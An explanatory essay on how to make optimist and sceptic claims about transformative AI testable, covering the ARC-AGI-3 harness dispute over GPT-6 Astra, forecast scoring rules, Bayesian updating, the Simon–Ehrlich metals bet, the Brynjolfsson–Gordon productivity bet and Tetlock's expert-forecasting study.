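# Testing the claims of technology optimists and sceptics about transformative AI

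## What optimists and sceptics dispute, and what makes a claim testable

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The people who build AI systems, the economists who study them and the wider public are divided over whether it will come and how soon. Optimists expect the technology to bring large change soon, while sceptics expect the change to be smaller or slower. The two camps often continue to disagree despite having much the same evidence, so some of their members have looked for observable facts that would settle the dispute. They have made bets, scored old predictions, run forecasting tournaments and experiments, and argued with opponents under agreed rules. However, the two sides often do not know what they disagree about, and these attempts can only succeed when they do.

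### One score, two readings

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of machine intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) made up of 135 environments that resemble small video games. Players get no instructions and have to discover by trial what the controls do and how to win. People with no preparation solved every environment, while the best AI model in the launch tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring rule widens that gap. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a human reference player took by the number the model took, then squares the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1% of the credit. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will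 warn when AGI arrives*, François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests, said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely means AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.

The rapid improvement came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize published two top scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the software that passes a model the state of the game and manages its memory. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for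 the model.

OpenAI used the higher figure in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and wrote that the model "saturates" the benchmark. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, also found the model impressive, but he denied that success on the benchmark proved AGI and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the test measures one very specific part of AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, because the test environments have fixed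 rules and closed-ended goals and the real world mostly does not.

Brockman and Marcus do not disagree about what Astra scored. They disagree about what follows from it.

### Three levels of claim

Claims about AI can concern capability, deployment or transformation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study whose prose was written mostly by language models under human direction, distinguishes the three. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Transformation starts when the effects on productivity, jobs or security become measurable at scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right,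 because the first is predicting capability and the second transformation.

The lag between the levels varies widely. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues cite both examples and warn against assuming that the old lags will hold for AI, because software spreads through the internet and capable systems might help deploy themselves.

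People often use evidence from one of these levels to support claims about another. Brockman's "era" is a claim about history, but a large part of the public evidence for it was a set of test scores. Sceptics do the reverse when they use economic evidence to dispute a claim about capability. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to a *Nature* essay which held that AI already has human-level intelligence. Some of their reply is about capability. They argue that companies train models for the tests, and that performance degrades when conditions shift even slightly. But they also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI.

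This economic evidence is relevant to a claim about capability only if firms would quickly find and exploit a system with human-level intelligence. They might, but that is a separate assumption about managers, regulation and habit, and the electricity precedent is evidence against it. Acemoglu's figure is also a projection, so it is not observed evidence against any claim. Optimists who predict a new economic era from benchmark results need the same assumption about fast adoption, and they have no more right than sceptics to take it for granted.

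### Definitions, causes, forecasts and values

People discussing the same level can still disagree in several ways. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many leading figures in AI. They had language models break each guest's argument about AI risk into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. The models then paired arguments from worried and unworried guests and looked for contradictions. If resolving one contradiction would also remove another, the analysis marked the first as a root.

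On existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, 40.1% of the roots were causal claims and 25.7% were forecasts. Current facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the roots. On jobs, 47.8% of the roots were forecasts and 37.8% were causal claims. Values were prominent only in the argument about AI and human relationships, where they made up about a third of the contradictions, but that part of the sample was too small for this higher share to be statistically significant.

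These results are about podcast guests, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the extraction was accurate but much weaker evidence that the later classification of contradictions was. Still, the low share of factual disputes fits the Astra case, where everyone accepted the scores. The Astra dispute involves all four of the remaining kinds of disagreement.

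Definitions come first because they are the easiest to fix. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet one definition and fail the other. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that she could not judge Astra to be AGI because no definition is stable enough. Wording also matters in surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Experiments cannot settle a dispute about what a word means, but the disputants can agree on a meaning, or drop the word and argue about what they meant by it.

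The causal dispute about Astra is over why it succeeded. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, and Marcus said the key question is how robust that ability is. Researchers can study this by changing the games in ways the developers did not anticipate. Marcus also expects trouble with real-world tasks, a forecast that can be tested over time if somebody records the results. Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all, which is a question about values that measurement will not answer.

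Many disputes mix causal questions with questions of value. Koçak and colleagues compare Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both accept that AI will eliminate jobs, but they disagree about two causal questions: whether the gains will spread or concentrate, and whether displaced workers will recover without new policy. They also disagree about two questions of value, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms. Evidence could in principle resolve the causal questions without ending their disagreement about values.

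The word "optimist" can describe a view about AI's risks or about how much AI will change and how soon. Koçak and colleagues use it for people who are relaxed about AI risk, so they class the computer scientist Yann LeCun as an optimist on existential risk and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as a pessimist. On the size and speed of change, the labels are nearly reversed. LeCun argues that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that more capable systems will arrive gradually. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he fears the result. In a dispute about how much will change and how soon, someone who expects upheaval within a few years is an optimist even if the prospect terrifies him. A bet on when the change will arrive cannot settle whether it is welcome, because that is a question of values.

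### From a slogan to a test

Nobody could say in 2030 whether the claim "AI will soon do most office work" had come true. To make it testable, someone first has to choose which of the three levels it refers to, since the verb "do" fits all of them. They then have to supply a measure, a threshold, a date, a data source and a judge. Together these form the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome of a prediction or bet. Here is an invented version of the claim for each level.

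| | What systems can do | How widely people use them | What changes in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of 500 office tasks, a random sample from ten large occupations, that a system on public sale completes unaided as well as an experienced employee | Share of US office workers who say AI produced over half of their finished work in the past week | Number of people in office and administrative jobs in the US |
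| Threshold | At least 80% | At least 50% | At most half the 2025 figure |
| Date | End of 2029 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Source | Blind ratings by professionals, with public rules on tools and time limits | A national survey with its wording fixed in advance | Official employment statistics |
| Judge | A panel of three people whom both sides accept | A survey researcher whom both sides accept | An economist whom both sides accept |

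One person could give these claims probabilities of 85%, 40% and 5% without contradiction. The employment version also has a flaw. If cheaper office work leads firms to want much more of it, AI could do most of the work while employment hardly falls. The claim would then fail on its criteria even though its author was right in substance. Criteria therefore need to match the original idea as well as be clear.

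A testable claim about a benchmark score has to specify the harness. Suppose that in March 2026 two people had bet on whether a model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. In September, one could have claimed the money because Astra scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, and the other could have refused to pay because it scored 62.7% in the Standard one. The choice of harness mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard result, as TNW pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The same article found that a popular comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses, and TNW admitted that it had printed the comparison itself. In the Standard harness the scores were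 62.7% and 7.8%, still an enormous jump.

Even "better than humans" would have been ambiguous, because the human baseline was not always the same. At launch, according to The Decoder, it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that baseline was the median player who had completed the level.

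Walsh came close to a testable claim when he said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The claim has a rough measure, but it lacks a date, a limit on how long people may search, and a judge of what is trivial. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but it would be weak evidence that Astra falls short of OpenAI's charter definition, which requires only the ability to do most economically valuable work.

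Making a forecast precise enough to test can narrow what it covers. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put AGI at about 2033, while the survey of researchers put it at 2047. Sarma and colleagues suspect that resolution criteria explain part of the difference, because a platform has to choose concrete milestones, which are narrower than what most people mean by AGI and therefore easier to reach. A forecast can be accurate about its milestone but still mislead readers about when AGI in the broader sense will arrive.

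### Scoring a probability

Careful forecasters state probabilities. A single outcome can make a probability such as 70% better or worse than another forecast, but not right or wrong. The Brier score measures this as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 and a forecast of 95% scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025.

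The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who said 70% gave the failure a 30% chance, and someone who said 95% gave it a 5% chance. With natural logarithms, their scores are ln 0.30 = −1.20 and ln 0.05 = −3.00, and the score closer to zero is better.

| Forecast | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event fails | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens |
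|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 95% | 0.9025 | −3.00 | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat extreme confidence. The worst possible Brier score is 1, so when an event does not happen, a forecast of 99% scores only slightly worse than one of 95%. The logarithmic score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 100% to an event that does not happen scores minus infinity, and their average stays at minus infinity however well they forecast afterwards.

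The Brier and logarithmic scores use squares and logarithms because scoring a forecast by its plain distance from the outcome rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and states a probability *p* expects a distance of 0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, which equals 0.7 − 0.4*p*. This is smallest when *p* is 1, so she does best by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster whose real belief is *q* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². The slope of this expression in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so her expected score is best when she states her real belief. The same is true of the logarithmic score.

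A single event is weak evidence about a forecaster. Events that deserve a 95% probability fail to happen one time in twenty, so the forecaster who scored 0.9025 may have been right to be confident. A better test is calibration over many forecasts, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose one person gives each of twenty events a 95% probability, another gives each 70%, and nineteen happen. The confident forecaster's average Brier score is 0.0475 and the cautious one's is 0.11. If only fourteen happen, the averages are 0.2725 and 0.21, so the cautious forecaster does better. Disputes about transformative AI rarely involve twenty comparable events.

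### What an outcome can move

A score compares forecasters. How far an outcome should change anyone's mind about the larger dispute is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in the form of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true. Suppose the fast view is that AI will transform the economy within a decade, and the slow view is that it won't. An optimist gives the fast view a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, while a sceptic gives it 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

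Suppose an AI model passes 90% on a new benchmark within a year of the benchmark's release. Suppose also that this was 95% likely on the fast view and 90% likely on the slow view, since many sceptics also expect rapid progress on benchmarks. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.264, which takes her from 20% to 20.9%, and the optimist moves from 80% to 80.9%. If the ratio were exactly 1, neither would move. Both are right to stay almost where they were, even if newspapers call the result a breakthrough.

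The fast and slow views differ sharply on some outcomes, such as whether there will be a year of economic growth far above anything in living memory before 2032. Suppose the probability of such a year is 40% if the fast view is right and 2% if the slow view is right. If the growth arrives, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the sceptic's odds on the fast view rise from 0.25 to 5, or from 20% to 83%. It would take about 55 independent benchmark results to move her as far. If the growth does not arrive, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.98, or about 0.61, and the optimist's confidence in the fast view falls only from 80% to 71%. An event that is unlikely even under the fast view can therefore be strong evidence against the slow view if it happens, while its absence is only weak evidence against the fast view.

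The logarithmic score uses the same arithmetic. In the earlier example, the event did not happen, and the two forecasters had given that outcome probabilities of 30% and 5%. The ratio of these probabilities is 6, and the gap between the forecasters' scores is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.79. Two people's scores can therefore differ widely only if they gave clearly different probabilities to the same event. Opponents often don't do this for the near future, as with the scenario AI 2027 and the essay AI as Normal Technology.

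The Astra result is hard to use in this way. Brockman took it as a sign that AGI had arrived. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, saw Astra build such models and called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The likelihood ratio depends on how probable each man's view made the result in March, and an estimate that either of them gave in September, after the score was public, would be very weak evidence of that. ARC Prize reported that before the launch its staff had hypothesised that efficiency of action would continue to distinguish humans from machines, which the September results contradicted.

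## Two bets on economic statistics: metal prices and productivity

A bet commits both sides to a prediction before anyone knows the result. Brockman and Marcus had not committed themselves in this way over ARC-AGI-3. Economic statistics are convenient to bet on because markets and government agencies produce them anyway and neither bettor controls them. The best-known bet of this kind was on metal prices.

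### Five metals

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population was growing faster than the supply of food and resources, and that catastrophe would follow. The economist Julian Simon thought this ignored how people respond to scarcity. He argued that when a resource runs short, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less, recycle and develop substitutes. He called human inventiveness "the ultimate resource" and expected raw materials to become cheaper in the long run even as population grew. Simon was the technology optimist in this dispute and Ehrlich the sceptic.

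Ehrlich had written that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to take that bet or, more realistically, to stake $10,000 that raw materials whose prices governments did not control would not become more expensive in the long run. He let his opponent choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, all of which they expected to rise sharply in price. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, $1,000 in total, at the prices of 29 September 1980, and set the payoff for ten years later.

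In 1990 the two sides would price the same quantities of metal again and adjust for inflation. If the basket cost more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, and only if the metals became worthless, while Simon's potential loss had no limit.

The inflation adjustment mattered a great deal because US consumer prices rose by almost 60% over the decade, so a metal whose dollar price stayed the same became more than a third cheaper in real terms. Chromium went from $3.90 a pound to $3.70, a fall of 5% in dollars and about 40% after inflation. Tin went from $8.72 to $3.88, a real fall of about 72%. Three of the five metals became cheaper in dollars and all five did in real terms, although the world's population had grown by more than 800 million. The basket had lost nearly 58% of its real value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich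 mailed Simon a cheque for $576.07.

### Other decades

Many people took the result as proof that technology would overcome scarcity. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested that reading by running the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Simon would have won 38.4% of the time. Ehrlich would have won the rest and, as Kiel and colleagues stress, by a wide margin. The decade the two men bet on was among the fifteen worst for Ehrlich's side.

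The 38.4% figure is uncertain because the ten-year periods behind it overlap. Starting one each year gives 99 periods between 1900 and 2008, but the period that starts in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the one that starts in 1951. One long boom in metal prices can therefore produce many consecutive wins for Ehrlich. The data contain only about ten separate decades, too few to estimate how often Simon should expect to win in future, but enough to show that his win in 1990 was not typical.

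The winner depends on the dates and goods chosen. The asset manager Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The economist Mark Perry found a clear downward trend in a broad index of inflation-adjusted commodity prices from 1934 to 2013, and concluded that Simon was "more right than lucky".

Neither theory strongly predicted how metal prices would move in a particular decade. Simon's claim was about the long run, and the mechanism he described starts with a price rise, so metals could become more expensive in some decades. The catastrophe Ehrlich predicted did not depend on the price of tin in 1990. Suppose someone thought a price fall over the decade was 60% likely if Simon's theory was right and 45% likely if Ehrlich's was. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, so a person who began at 50% on Simon's theory should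 have moved to 57% after he won, a much smaller change than the bet's fame would suggest.

### The bet that Simon refused

Ehrlich paid the bet but did not change his view. In a 1998 book he wrote that he and his fellow scientists had always considered renewable resources a more important sign of the state of the planet, but had accepted the bet anyway. He also pointed out that the prices of the five metals had risen between 1950 and 1975.

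One objection to the first of these defences is that Simon had let Ehrlich choose the materials, and the published challenge mentioned grain, which is renewable. But the defence has some merit, because much of what worried Ehrlich, such as the condition of soils and the survival of species, has no market price, or has one that leaves out the damage. The idea that price measures scarcity was part of Simon's theory, so Ehrlich accepted his opponent's indicator (an observable fact that stands in for a wider claim) when he agreed to bet on prices.

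Simon offered to raise the stakes to $20,000, again on any resources and any dates. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider countered by offering to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends that they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004.

- **Climate and air:** higher global temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone in the lower atmosphere, and more sulphur dioxide emitted in Asia.
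- **Land, food and wildlife:** less cropland, soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person, less firewood per person in developing countries, less virgin tropical forest, and fewer species.
- **People:** more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon refused. He compared the offer to a dispute about whether athletes would perform better at the next Olympics than at the last. He wanted to bet on the performances, he said, and his opponents wanted to bet on the state of the track or the weather. He cared about how well people lived, and several of the fifteen trends could "get worse" while people lived better. For example, farmers need less cropland to feed each person when yields rise, and families burn less wood when they can afford better fuels.

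His analogy doesn't fit the whole list. Deaths from AIDS are about as direct a measure of human welfare as there is, and the gap between rich and poor isn't much like the weather either. Still, he had good reason to decline many of the items. A person can expect carbon dioxide to rise and human life to improve, so a rise would not have shown which view was right. By a later count, Simon would have lost on eleven of the fifteen trends. At $1,000 each, that would have cost him $7,000 on balance, and he could have paid it without giving up anything he believed about resources.

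Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on terms for a second bet. In 1996, Simon bet David South, a professor of forestry at Auburn University, $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over the next five years. Timber has a market price, as Simon wanted, and is renewable, as Ehrlich wanted. Simon conceded after a year and paid early. Hardly anyone remembers that he lost this bet. Five years of timber prices are no better a test of his theory than ten years of metal prices.

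### A bet on American productivity

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University have an open bet that bears directly on AI. It is about labour productivity, the amount of goods and services an economy produces per hour of work. They registered it on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. The stakes are $400, but Brynjolfsson called the wager "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

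Gordon is the sceptic. As Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) summarise his position, the burst of growth that computers brought before 2004 was a one-time gain from installing them across the economy, and this century's inventions matter much less than plumbing, mechanisation and electricity did. On this view, America has returned to its normal slow growth. Brynjolfsson expects AI to do what those earlier inventions did. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, and Syverson (2026) gives the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer as examples, each of which sped up productivity growth. Syverson leaves open whether AI will do the same, and notes that American labour productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year during the 2010s.

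Andrew McAfee, a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson, gives the terms of the bet in his essay *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon wins otherwise.

So far Brynjolfsson is ahead. Productivity in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 2.2% between the fourth quarter of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). That covers 27 of the bet's 40 quarters, or 6.75 years out of ten. The growth needed in the remaining 3.25 years follows from compound interest:

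- An average of 1.8% over ten years multiplies productivity by 1.018^10 = 1.195.
- Growth so far has multiplied it by 1.022^6.75 = 1.158.
- The rest of the decade has to supply 1.195 / 1.158 = 1.032, and the annual rate that does so over 3.25 years is 1.032^(1/3.25) − 1, or about 1.0%.

Gordon therefore wins only if productivity grows by less than about 1.0% a year from now on. The official average is rounded, so the exact threshold could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%. Marketplace put typical growth since the early 2000s at 1% to 1.5% a year, so Gordon needs growth at or below the bottom of that range. If growth drops to 1.5%, its average between 2007 and 2019, the ten-year figure will still be about 2.0%, so Gordon could be right about the pace for the rest of the decade and still lose.

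Part of the lead comes from a data revision. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 but left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity. The revision and a new quarter of growth lifted the average from 2.0% to 2.2%. The table shows the dividing line between the two men based on the official figures at four points in time.

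| Official data | Average growth so far | Years left | Growth above which Brynjolfsson wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the third quarter of 2025, before the March revision | 2.0% | 4.25 | 1.5% |
| To the fourth quarter of 2025, after it | 2.2% | 4 | 1.2% |
| To the second quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 3.5 | 1.2% |
| To the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 3.25 | 1.0% |

RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Commerce Department had raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, which will probably increase that quarter's productivity figure too. The effect on the bet is small, because an extra percentage point of annualised growth in one quarter adds only about 0.04 points to a 27-quarter average.

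Two details of the wording could affect the result, but probably only if the final average is very close to 1.8%. The official average starts from the level at the end of 2019, so it includes growth during the first quarter of 2020, but someone could read the terms as starting the count after that quarter. The bureau's quarterly series also includes government enterprises, which the word "private" seems to exclude.

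### The productivity J-curve

If growth collapses and Gordon wins, an optimist would have an explanation ready, which Brynjolfsson helped to develop. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson about why productivity was improving slowly while AI was improving quickly. Between 2010 and 2016, for example, the error rate of software that labels photographs in a large standard collection fell from over 30% to under 5%. The three economists later called one possible explanation the "productivity J-curve".

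A firm that wants to profit from a new general-purpose technology has to retrain its staff, reorganise its work and collect data. This takes many hours and creates something of lasting value. Statisticians count the hours but mostly don't count the result as output, because nobody sells it. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms are investing and rises steeply when the investment starts to raise output, tracing a J-shaped curve.

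A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years it takes five of them off production to redesign its work around AI. Measured output per worker falls from 1.00 to 0.95 because the statistics leave out the valuable asset the firm is building. In the third year the five return to production and everyone makes 10% more than before the redesign. Measured productivity rises from 0.95 to 1.10, or almost 16%, which overstates the improvement because the starting figure was too low.

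A low average in 2029 is therefore compatible with the view that AI will transform the economy, as long as firms are still in the dip of the J-curve. But the J-curve can explain only a limited shortfall. If uncounted investment is a constant share of output, it lowers measured productivity by the same proportion every year and does not change its growth rate, so the share has to keep rising to hold measured growth down for a whole decade. If true growth were 2.5% a year and measured growth were 1.8%, uncounted investment as a share of businesses' true output would have to be 6.6 percentage points higher in 2029 than in 2019. That increase would be in addition to spending on data centres and purchased software, which the statistics do count.

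If firms were investing on that scale, they would report large amounts of staff time spent on training and redesign, and investors would value them well above the assets on their books. An optimist who lost the bet could use such evidence to make a serious case that the gains were still on their way. The low figure alone would not support that claim, because an optimist could make it after any low figure, including one in 2039.

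The bet doesn't allow for any of this. By accepting a closing date, Brynjolfsson committed himself to the claim that the gains would outweigh the dip by the end of 2029. If he loses, his claim about timing will be wrong, but his broader claim about AI could still be right. Philosophers of science call the claim about timing an auxiliary assumption. It links a general view to a prediction, and someone can give it up and still hold the general view. Other economists are more cautious about dates. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool that makes invention easier. They take this as a sign of faster productivity growth in the future, without tying it to the current decade.

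### What else raises productivity

If Brynjolfsson wins, as now looks likely, the sceptics will have their own reply: the bet is about productivity, and AI is only one of the things that affect it. In its Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release, the agency lists technology alongside capital investment, how fully firms use their capacity, the organisation of production, managerial skill and the effort of the workforce. An analysis from RAND describes labour productivity as the sum of separate components. In the usual version there are three:

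growth in output per hour = contribution of more capital per hour + contribution of a more skilled workforce + growth in total factor productivity

Acemoglu's estimate concerned the last term, which comes closest to measuring whether an economy has found better ways to produce things. The bet is on the left-hand side, so growth in any term on the right counts towards the result. For example, a company that fills a warehouse with new machines raises output per hour even if it doesn't use AI.

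In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Phil Luck argues that recent productivity growth may be a passing effect of the business cycle. He cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco series that measures total factor productivity after removing the effect of working the same people and equipment harder. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, it grew by 0.07%, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The gap is striking, but it covers only four quarters of a ten-year bet. It is also weaker evidence against the optimists than it seems, because measured total factor productivity would also be weak if firms were putting effort into uncounted investment. The figure is therefore consistent with both the J-curve and Luck's explanation.

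The timing of the growth is another reason for doubt. Almost three of the bet's ten years had passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots did not cause the productivity growth in that period. Growth has also not sped up since companies began to adopt chatbots widely. In the year to the third quarter of 2026 productivity rose by 2.1%, which is slightly below the average since 2019 and equal to the average since 1947.

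Some of the growth may still come from AI. Marketplace mentions Brynjolfsson's own research on customer service agents, whose productivity rose by as much as 34% after they started using a language model. If work that makes up 3% of all hours saw gains of that size, national output per hour would rise by about 1%, which is more than half of one year's growth at the rate the two men bet on. We can't tell from the national average whether this has happened, because a 1% gain spread over several years is hard to separate from other influences.

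The threshold is low as well. An average of 1.9% would win Brynjolfsson the bet, but it would be below the postwar norm and would not indicate a transformed economy. The bet still works as a test of Gordon's forecast that growth would stay slow. To test whether AI was the cause, the two could have bet on whether productivity growth in the industries that used AI most would exceed growth in those that used it least by a margin agreed in advance.

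## How experts explain failed forecasts: Tetlock's study

Ehrlich lost his bet on metals and kept his view, and both sides of the productivity bet have an explanation ready in case they lose. Two bets are too few to establish how often experts explain failed forecasts this way, or whether their explanations are sound. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades investigating both questions. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it unclear what the word "expert" meant. He collected predictions that could later be checked, waited for the outcomes, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

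### The forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He asked them for forecasts inside and outside their own fields and had collected 82,361 by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Experts usually rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes, such as a situation getting better, staying the same or getting worse, on a scale from 0 to 10, as Collins describes in *Expert Political judgment*. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives a total of about 28,000 predictions, which fits the larger figure if each prediction comprised three probabilities.

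Tetlock wanted numbers because forecasts in ordinary language are hard to prove wrong. He and his colleagues pointed out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that "this might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.9. He also needed many forecasts, because a single failure may be bad luck. Friedman (2025) makes the same point in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* about generals who expect to win a battle and lose it.

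The experts barely outperformed well-informed non-experts, if at all, and both groups did badly against simple rules, such as predicting that the recent past will continue. More sophisticated statistical models beat the experts by a wide margin, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. On the three-outcome questions, the experts often did worse than someone who gave every outcome the same chance.

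The last of these findings made the book famous. The journalist Jonah Lehrer, introducing an interview with Tetlock, wrote that a dart-throwing chimp would have beaten the vast majority of the professionals. But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did, and deny that the study showed the experts were no better than chimps. They write that it showed experts struggled to beat people from other fields, and had trouble beating forecasts based on past frequencies on questions about leaders, policies and the economy.

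Part of the confusion is that an expert can know something about a subject and still score worse than a chimp.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is one component of a Brier score. Another is discrimination, how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Someone who says 50% every time, when half the events happen, has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

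To split a score into the two, put all the forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of all the events that happened. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and *b*. Both averages give larger groups more weight. The last term depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

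Suppose three people forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. The last term is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 80% for five events, 20% for five | 50% for all ten | 90% for five events, 10% for five |
| Events that happened | 3 of the first five, 2 of the second | 5 of 10 | 4 of the first five, 1 of the second |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
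| Discrimination | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The events Ana put at 80% happened 60% of the time, and those she put at 20% happened 40% of the time. Both gaps are 0.2, so her calibration error is 0.04. Both shares are 0.1 away from the overall 50%, so her discrimination is 0.01.

Ana knows something that Ben doesn't, because the events she thought likely did happen more often. Ben still beats her, because her overconfidence worsens her score more than her knowledge improves it. If she had said 60% and 40% instead, her calibration error would have been zero and her score would have been 0.24, better than Ben's 0.25. Cleo is overconfident too, but she separates the events well enough to make up for it.

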